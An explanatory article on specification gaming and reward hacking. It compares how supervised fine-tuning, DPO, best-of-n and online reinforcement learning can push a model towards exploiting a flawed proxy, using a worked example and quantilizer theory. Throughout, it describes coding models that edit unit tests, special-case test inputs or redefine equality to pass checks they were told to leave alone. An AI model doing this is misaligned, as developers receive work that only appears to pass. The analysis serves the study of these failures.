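# Does Removing an Optimizer's Search over Its Own Outputs Reduce Specification Gaming?

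## What is specification gaming, and what does it mean for a training method to search?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the objective an AI system's designers wrote down without achieving what they wanted. The term comes up most in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, collects around 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. Much of the literature calls this behaviour reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the two terms interchangeably.

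Every case of specification gaming involves two objectives. The true objective is what the designers want, and the proxy objective is the imperfect score or dataset that training uses in its place. Some training methods sample outputs from the model, score them against the proxy and reinforce those that score well. Others train the model on a fixed set of examples, without sampling new outputs from it. These methods might reduce gaming because they give the model less chance to find a flaw in the proxy, but whether they do depends on what "search" means and what counts as less gaming.

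### A coding model that edits the tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding model to fix a bug and accepts any change that makes the project's unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with an expected result. The true objective is code that does what the description asks for, and the proxy objective is passing all the tests. The two agree as long as the model can fix the bug. If it can't, and it is allowed to edit the test file, changing the expected result earns the same score as fixing the bug.

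Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models do this. They took tasks from two existing coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real multi-file software), and altered the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the description called for 2. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and on 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. Besides editing the tests, models wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the tests, redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true, or counted calls to a function so that the same input could return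 different answers.

These tricks exploit different weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes a flawed score from an environment with too few constraints, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Special-casing exploits the score, because the tests check too few inputs to distinguish a real solution from a lookup table. Editing the test file exploits the environment. Making the files read-only prevents this, but the other tricks persisted when Zhong and colleagues did so.

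How common such cheating still is depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of its own tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8% in December 2026, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last in the same tests with 62.8%, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). These figures do not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models differ in many other ways and a model's rate can change sharply without any training. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on one set of impossible tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on frontier models that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's accepted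 cheat. Learning what search contributes requires training the same starting model in different ways.

### Policies, reward models and distance

Comparing training methods takes a little notation. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A language model writes its response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

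$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before $y_t$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the optimization in question. Usually it is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good example answers, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_{\text{SFT}}$.

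A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. Its training data are comparisons: people, or another AI model, look at two answers and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choices by assuming that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

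Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training then adjusts $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The comparisons constrain the scores on answers like those in the dataset, and scores on other answers are extrapolations.

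KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. If training makes the model always give one answer that the reference policy gave 1% of the time, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, whether that answer is excellent or a cheat.

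Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximizes the expected reward-model score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy can be trained toward the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. Its method, DPO, fits the policy directly to a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. IPO and SLiC do the same with different loss functions. An RLHF run and a DPO run can therefore have the same formal objective, even though only the RLHF run involves a search over the model's own outputs.

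### What "search" runs together

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. So a policy that exploits the proxy's flaw almost always exists, and search matters because it may find that policy. Whether training finds it depends on where the outputs come from, what scores them and how many rounds of selection follow one another. These three factors vary separately, though the word "search" covers all of them.

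A fixed dataset holds outputs from people, from another model or from an earlier version of the same model, while on-policy sampling generates outputs from the current model. If no answer in the dataset edits a test file, training never directly rewards an edit, whereas a model that samples its own answers may produce one by chance. Offline training can still involve some sampling. In the DPO pipeline, the reference policy generates two answers to each prompt and people mark the better one before training begins. Developers who reuse a public dataset skip this step, and the answers in it may come from a different model.

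The scorer can be a person, a reward model or an automatic check such as a test suite. Stored judgments cover only the answers in the dataset, but a reward model returns a score for any answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as reinforcement learning changes the policy, its outputs move further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A test suite doesn't extrapolate, but it can have gaps like those the impossible coding tasks exposed.

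The number of rounds determines whether one selection can build on another. Drawing 1,000 answers and keeping the best is still only one round. If the model is then trained on that answer and sampled again, a trick that appeared once in a thousand answers can become common enough for the next round to refine. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, draw this contrast between best-of-n sampling, which searches close to the initial policy, and reinforcement learning, where each step modifies the policy from the previous step. Gradient steps alone do not count as rounds, because an offline run can take thousands of them without scoring any new output.

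Common training methods fall at different points on these scales. PPO and GRPO, in the last row, are the two best-known algorithms for online reinforcement learning on language models.

| Method | Where outputs come from | What scores them | Successive rounds of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed dataset of example answers | Nothing during training; someone chose the examples beforehand | None during training |
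| Offline preference methods (DPO, IPO, SLiC) | Fixed pairs of answers | Stored human or AI comparisons | One, before training |
| Best-of-n sampling | n fresh answers from a fixed model | Reward model or automatic check | One, at the moment of use |
| Repeated filtered fine-tuning | Fresh answers from the model at the start of each round | Reward model or automatic check | A few |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO, GRPO) | Fresh answers from the current model at every update | Reward model or automatic check | One per update, often thousands |

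In filtered fine-tuning (the fourth row), the model writes several answers, a filter keeps the high scorers, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. The method combines imitation with search. Even a single supervised run reflects a round of selection if a filter picked its examples.

DPO and PPO differ in three ways at once. If the PPO model games more, the cause could be the fresh outputs, the reward model's errors on outputs far from its training data, or the compounding of changes over rounds of training. Intermediate methods can help separate these causes. Best-of-n keeps the reward model and the fresh outputs but removes the compounding. Another option is to apply DPO's loss to new pairs of outputs from the current model.

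### Two readings of the question

Whether removing search reduces gaming can be a question about behaviour. To test this, one trains the same model with and without search, gives both versions tasks of the kind they were trained on, and sees which exploits the proxy more. On this reading, there is an obvious case for yes. Krakovna and colleagues noted that a very good reinforcement learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended outcome. But they also attributed gaming to the misspecified task rather than the algorithm, and a weaker algorithm does not fix the task.

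The question can also be about what the model has learned. Suppose one coding model has learned to implement the description, while another has learned to get the tests to pass from projects whose test files were all locked. Neither edits tests on projects like those, so counting edited tests will not distinguish them. Their behaviour differs when they are given a test file they can edit. The second model is a case of misgeneralization, in which a learned behaviour or goal fits the training data but differs from the intended one in new situations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise separates research on reward hacking, where agents do well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one, from research on goal misgeneralization, where deployed agents have goals that conflict with those the training objective encodes. A training method could therefore produce few exploits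 on familiar tasks even if the model has not learned the intended goal.

### Less gaming, compared at equal what?

Even if behaviour is all that matters, researchers measure gaming in ways that can disagree. Gray Swan counts unmistakable cheats, as do Zhong and colleagues. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, has the agent work against visible tests that check features one at a time, then runs held-out tests that combine the features. It measures gaming as the difference between the two pass rates. Gao and colleagues did something similar with reward models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and used the gap between proxy and gold scores to measure how far the proxy overstated the result.

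*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is roughly the reference policy here. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they normally do. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy brings the true reward below what the base policy achieved. Under this definition, a model can have a wide gap between its proxy and true scores without reward hacking, as long as its true reward hasn't fallen below the base policy's.

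The choice of what to hold equal between methods matters at least as much. Gao and colleagues concluded in 2022 that KL divergence from the reference policy should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. In their experiments with GPT-3-series models, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n did, and both improvement and overoptimization (the stage at which further optimization of the proxy lowers the true objective) occurred at higher KL. Picking the best of 1,000 answers uses only about 6 nats. At equal KL, reinforcement learning may therefore look safer because it has optimized less. A policy can also drift in directions that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

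They also considered comparing methods at equal proxy score instead, and on that measure their two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with the larger gap between proxy and gold scores but peaked at a higher gold score. This comparison suits offline methods poorly because DPO trains no separate reward model whose score could be matched. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, therefore used KL to compare DPO, IPO and SLiC, and used GPT-4's judgments of the outputs in place of the gold score.

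A developer with a fixed labelling budget would rather give each method the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning uses them to train a reward model, which can then score any number of further outputs, while an offline method trains only on the compared pairs. Such a test therefore evaluates two whole pipelines, which is useful for choosing between them but less useful for identifying which component caused the specification gaming.

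Comparing methods at equal true performance would show whether one games less only because it is less capable. A method that barely changes the reference policy, for example, will add hardly any gaming but also hardly any usefulness. *ImpossibleBench* found a similar trade-off without any training. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Allowing several submissions with feedback, a small amount of search at the time of use, raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Comparing at equal true performance requires a measurement of the true objective. In experiments, a gold reward model or an exact check provides this measurement, but ordinary training runs usually lack it.

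## How far can each method push a model towards a flaw?

A model games its objective more than before only if some flawed output becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy. Each method has its own limit on that increase, which is easy to calculate in a small example. Suppose a coding model faces a bug it can't fix. It edits the test file in one attempt out of 1,000, and that attempt gets a proxy score of 1. Its other attempts fail the tests and score 0. The true objective counts the edit as a failure too, so any rise in the average proxy score comes from gaming.

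### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling returns the edit whenever at least one of the n draws contains it, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

If a flaw appears in one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, the chance that at least one of n independent samples has it is about 1.6% for n = 16 and about 63% for n = 1,000. The model doesn't change, so on the next request each sample's chance of having the flaw is still one in 1,000.

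An output can win only if it is among the draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore can't make any output more than n times as likely as before, however wrong the scorer is. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for a finite set of outputs with no tied scores:

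$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Their difference is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Since $a^n-b^n=(a-b)(a^{n-1}+a^{n-2}b+\dots+b^{n-1})$ and each of the $n$ terms in the second bracket is at most 1, $F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$ is at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is the factor-of-$n$ bound. For the edited test file, $F=1$ and $F^-=0.999$.

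Beirami and colleagues also proved that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, while the true divergence in this example is 3.7.

A scorer can look accurate on average and still fail at large n. The one in this example judges 999 in 1,000 attempts correctly, so its mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs is 0.001. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. One term of the bound shrinks as n grows, because more draws make a good answer more likely. The other grows as $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error, because more draws also turn up rare answers that the scorer misjudges. With n = 1,000 and an error of 0.001, the second term is as large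 as the whole range of scores. Choosing n well avoids much of this problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a well-tuned n is optimal if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons against the reference policy's answers, though a large n still leads to reward hacking.

### Online reinforcement learning

No factor-of-n limit applies to online reinforcement learning. Its standard objective for language models is the expected score minus a KL penalty:

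$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy that maximizes it is the reference policy with every probability reweighted by an exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective as $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

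With β = 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies an output's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The edit's weight becomes 0.001 × 22,026 ≈ 22, against 0.999 for everything else combined, so the optimal policy gives the edit a probability of about 96%. That policy is 6.4 nats from the reference, so the penalty is 0.64, less than the 0.96 gained in score.

KL is a weak penalty here because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Huang and colleagues study the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio's deviation from 1. With the same β, the optimal probability of the edit in this example is only 1.1% under χ². The two penalties' coefficients aren't directly comparable, but the optimal ratio grows exponentially with $r/\beta$ under KL and only linearly under χ².

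An actual training run approaches the optimum through many small updates. In GRPO, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), each update has four steps:

1. The current policy writes a group of answers to each prompt (64 in DeepSeek's run).
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores every answer.
3. Each score $r_i$ becomes an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group: $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
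4. A gradient step raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one.

PPO, the older algorithm, differs mainly in the third step. It trains a second network, the value function, to predict the score, and computes the advantage from how the result compares with the prediction. Both algorithms then maximize a clipped objective. For each token it is

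$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch and $\varepsilon$ is now a small constant. If $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops rewarding a rise in a good token's probability once the rise reaches 20%. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss.

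In the running example, about 6% of groups of 64 contain the edit. In the other groups, every score is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the scores. When a group contains one edit, the edit's advantage is about 7.9 and each failed attempt's is about −0.13, a gap of roughly 8, although the scores differ by only 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formula for 0/1 scores. If a fraction $p$ of the answers succeed, the gap is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives rare successes extra weight, whether they are insights or cheats. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), subtracts the mean but skips the division, so the gap stays at 1.

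Clipping limits the incentive within a batch, but the next batch comes from the updated policy. If the edit depends on one unlikely token and the policy keeps sampling it, 38 successive 20% increases would raise that token's probability from one in a million to about one in 1,000.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works out a case in which the compounding is exact. Suppose training reaches its optimum, makes the resulting policy the new reference and starts again, as DeepSeek's iterative version of GRPO does at intervals. After k rounds, the policy matches the optimum of a single round with β/k, because the exponentials multiply. With β = 1, one round raises the edit's probability from 0.1% to only 0.27%, but five rounds raise it to 13%, seven to 52% and ten to 96%, the same as one round with β = 0.1. In the paper's experiments,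 resetting the reference and lowering β gave matching scores from the reward model, but resetting gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula for the optimum can't explain that difference, so the path the policy takes to the optimum also matters.

With a fixed reference policy, the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, so training can settle. But many recent projects leave the penalty out, according to *Learn from the Gap* (2026). *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because two H100 processors couldn't hold a reference model alongside the policy. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the edit from reaching 100%.

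The rise is slow at first. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as natural selection, in which types of answer that score above average become more common. With a 0/1 score and no KL penalty, the share of high-scoring answers, $m$, grows at a rate proportional to $[m(1-m)]^{3/2}$. By this equation, the edit spreads about 4,000 times faster when it makes up half of all answers than when it makes up one in 1,000. A developer who checks a run early may therefore see almost no gaming even when it will later become common.

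### Offline preference methods

DPO starts from the same optimum and works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. What remains is β times

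$$h=s(y_w)-s(y_l),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

with the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. Training has changed an answer's log-probability by $s(y)$, so $h$ measures how much training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer $y_w$ and away from the rejected one $y_l$. Making the recorded choices as probable as possible then means minimizing $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, averaged over the dataset. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round, as Rafailov and colleagues show.

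IPO and SLiC use the same $h$ with different losses, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares. The choice of loss matters a good deal if the edit is in the data. Suppose the dataset compares the edit with all the ordinary answers, so that the loss shifts the edit's odds against each of them equally. The last two columns of the table show the edit's probability at the minimum of each loss with β = 0.1. In one case the judges always prefer the edit, and in the other they prefer it 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry rate for a one-point lead.

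| Method | Loss for one pair | Edit's probability, judges unanimous | Edit's probability, judges prefer it 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Approaches 100% | 96% |
| IPO | $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | 13% | 1% |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$ | At least 96% | 96% |

With 73% agreement, DPO reaches the same 96% as reinforcement learning, as expected from its derivation. With unanimous judges, its loss keeps falling however large $h$ becomes, so DPO keeps increasing $h$ until training ends. IPO trains the policy towards a fixed gap and pulls it back if it overshoots. SLiC stops increasing $h$ once $\beta h$ reaches 1. An offline method can therefore push a model towards a flaw as far as online training does, provided the flaw is in the data and the judges preferred it.

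If the edit is not in the data, the loss does not include its probability, and offline training never scores a new output that might contain it. Whether the data contain the edit depends on how the developer collected them. If the developer collects two answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and each answer has the same one-in-1,000 chance of containing the edit, about 20 answers will contain it. A judge who notices the edit will probably mark that answer as the worse one, and training with the same loss will then make the edit less likely.

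Calandriello and colleagues also describe an online form of IPO, which draws both answers from the current policy and uses a trained preference model to choose between them. If the policy happens to produce an edit that the preference model favours, the next update makes that edit more common.

### A flaw the model almost never produces

Exploring means producing outputs whose scores are still unknown, and exploiting means raising the probability of outputs known to score well. Best-of-n explores by sampling n outputs, then exploits once by picking the highest-scoring one. Online reinforcement learning alternates between the two, so the outputs it reinforces in one round change which outputs it samples in the next. An offline method only exploits, using comparisons of outputs generated before training.

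A much rarer flaw shows the difference. Suppose the model edits the test file only once in a million attempts:

| | Edit starts at 1 in 1,000 | Edit starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 returns it | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| Best-of-1,000 returns it | 63% | 0.1% |
| Its probability at the KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.1 | 96% | 2.2% |
| Its probability at the KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
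| Chance that 100,000 draws from the reference policy include it | Almost 100% | 10% |

With β = 0.05, the optimal policy edits the file almost every time. However, about 90% of training runs that draw 100,000 attempts (rollouts) at this starting probability would never produce an edit. Those runs have the same objective and optimum as the others, but they have no edits to reinforce. Calculating the optimum shows which policy scores highest on the objective, though a run can fall far short of it if it explores too little.

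Huang and colleagues point out that a developer may need on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ samples to imitate the KL-regularized optimum by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting most of the draws, where $R$ is the range of the scores. With a range of 1, that is about 22,000 samples for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. Updating the policy between draws can avoid the need for so many samples, because high-scoring outputs are then more common in later draws.

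A run also has to find a flaw more than once, because one small update might raise the edit's probability only from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1.2 in 1,000,000. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, which averages over these chance encounters, a one-in-a-million flaw takes about 32 times as long to reach 50% as a one-in-1,000 flaw. A flaw with a starting probability of zero never appears.

### When honest solutions score just as well

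Suppose the model can now fix the bug, and 20% of its attempts are honest fixes, which also pass and score 1. Edits still make up 0.1%, so honest fixes outnumber them 200 to 1. Every formula above treats outputs with equal scores alike, so the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies edits and honest fixes by the same factor, and edits end up as 0.5% of outputs. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking approaches the same figure as n grows. In an offline dataset, judges who see only the test results would choose between an edit and an honest fix at random, and the DPO loss would leave the odds between the two unchanged.

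Selection still multiplies the number of edits by five, because it removes the failed attempts, but it no longer favours edits over honest fixes. Whichever was more common to begin with stays more common. If the model found an honest fix only once in 10,000 attempts, edits would outnumber fixes ten to one and would have about 91% of the probability. The impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench* are the extreme case, since no honest solution can pass them.

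The tie also breaks if the tests wrongly reject some honest fixes. If they reject half, the average score for honest work drops to 0.5, and with β = 0.1 and fixes at 20%, the edit's share at the optimum rises from 0.5% to 42%. Flaky or overly strict tests can therefore encourage gaming even when the model is able to do the task.

Training may not preserve the 200-to-1 ratio either. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the most common of several equally rewarded types of answer eventually replaces the others. That would remove the edits here, but it would make them universal wherever they started out as the most common type. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the expected-score objective, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Lowering β to push harder for correct answers can make the narrowing worse. *Binary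 Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a network can't represent the ideal optimum, a small β drives it towards ever fewer of the passing answers. A 0/1 score doesn't ensure that the remaining answers are honest.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the edit has a single starting probability, but that probability depends on the prompt, as GPT-5 showed under a stricter instruction. It also gives the proxy only one flaw. A real reward model may misjudge many kinds of output, each too rare to matter alone, and best-of-n or reinforcement learning needs to find only one of them.

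The largest omission is generalization between outputs. The calculations assume that an output's probability changes only when training acts on that output or when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so an update on one answer also changes others, including answers to different prompts. Suppose a run never samples an edited test file but rewards code that special-cases the test inputs. If this training also raises the chance of an edit from one in a million to one in 10,000, the next 100,000 attempts at that rate will almost certainly include one. The 10% figure in the table would then badly understate the risk. Generalization can also lower the risk, if rewarding honest fixes on easy bugs makes the model less likely to cheat on hard ones.

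Offline training spreads its effects in the same way. In their 2024 study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues had DPO-trained models answer prompts held out from training. They tested how well the length of each answer predicted the change in its log-probability from the reference policy. Length explained much more of the change in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. The smaller model had learned a simple feature of the training pairs and applied it to answers that no judge had compared. A flaw missing from an offline dataset can likewise become more probable if it shares a feature with the answers that the judges preferred.

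## Why expect less search to mean less gaming?

The argument for reducing search is that searching less keeps a model closer to behaviour people already trust, so it exploits the proxy's flaws less often. This argument is older than today's language models, and its simplest version has a short proof.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions $D$, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, with the same relative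 probabilities as in $D$. With $q=1$ it imitates the traders, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero its choice approaches the highest-scoring trade that any of them might make.

The selected actions made up a fraction $q$ of the trusted distribution and now make up all of the quantilizer's, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely: $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. Now let $h(a)\ge 0$ be the harm an action does that the proxy leaves out. Then

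$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[h(a)]=\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[h(a)]$$

If the traders do $10 of unrecorded harm per trade on average, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does at most $100 per trade on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which trades cause it.

No rule with the same protection gets a higher proxy score than a quantilizer. Suppose a designer wants the $1/q$ limit to hold for every possible kind of harm. Some kind of harm could come only from a single action $a$, and the limit holds for that harm only if the agent takes $a$ with probability at most $D(a)/q$. Because this could be true of any action, every action's probability is capped in this way. The agent then maximizes its proxy score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

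Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of limit, with n in place of $1/q$. A KL penalty doesn't, because KL divergence is an average over outputs, and a policy can use all the divergence it is allowed to make one output more likely. Take the coding model that can't fix a bug and edits the test file in one attempt out of 1,000. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ raises the edit's probability to 10%, and its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could raise that probability to about 75%.

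The strength of the bound depends on how rare cheating is in the trusted distribution. If human programmers edited the test file in 1% of cases, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could edit it every time without exceeding the bound. If nobody can solve a task honestly, the top-ranked outputs are all cheats, and lowering $q$ makes the quantilizer cheat more often.

The proof also assumes that the proxy errs in one direction, by overlooking harm and never by overlooking benefit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes this assumption. Suppose the proxy overrates the trusted behaviour by at most $k$ on average and underrates any single action by at most $b$. The quantilizer's expected true score is then at least

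$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[\text{proxy score}]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{(1-q)\,b}{q}$$

With $k=0.01$ and $q=0.1$, the possible loss is 0.1 if the proxy never underrates an action. If it can underrate actions by as much as 0.1, the possible loss rises to 1.0. Hidden benefits in the 90% of actions that the quantilizer discards may have been offsetting hidden harms in the 10% it keeps, which would make the trusted distribution look harmless on average. Carey proves that if the proxy can underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

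The argument also depends on what counts as an action. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately, with $q=0.1$, can make a particular sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then has to compare complete plans drawn from that distribution, and it benefits little from choosing each step well.

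Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control tasks with flawed proxies. In a driving task, the proxy rewarded distance to the right, and a reinforcement learning agent parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded for leaning forward, leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it would bounce forever. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations (901 drives, 3,835 robot runs and 380 pinball games) and achieved a better true score than the reinforcement learning agent on all three tasks.

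Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. The only substantial improvement was on the robot task, with $q=0.01$, and quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. These results support limiting search, but most of the protection came from staying close to the human demonstrations, and ranking them by the proxy clearly helped on only one of the three tasks.

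### Catastrophe from competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how badly a capable agent could do without a limit of this kind. The agent in its model knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected reward under a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. Both the proxy reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$ depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it, which makes them "consequentialist" in the paper's terms. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, as in training a system to imitate people.

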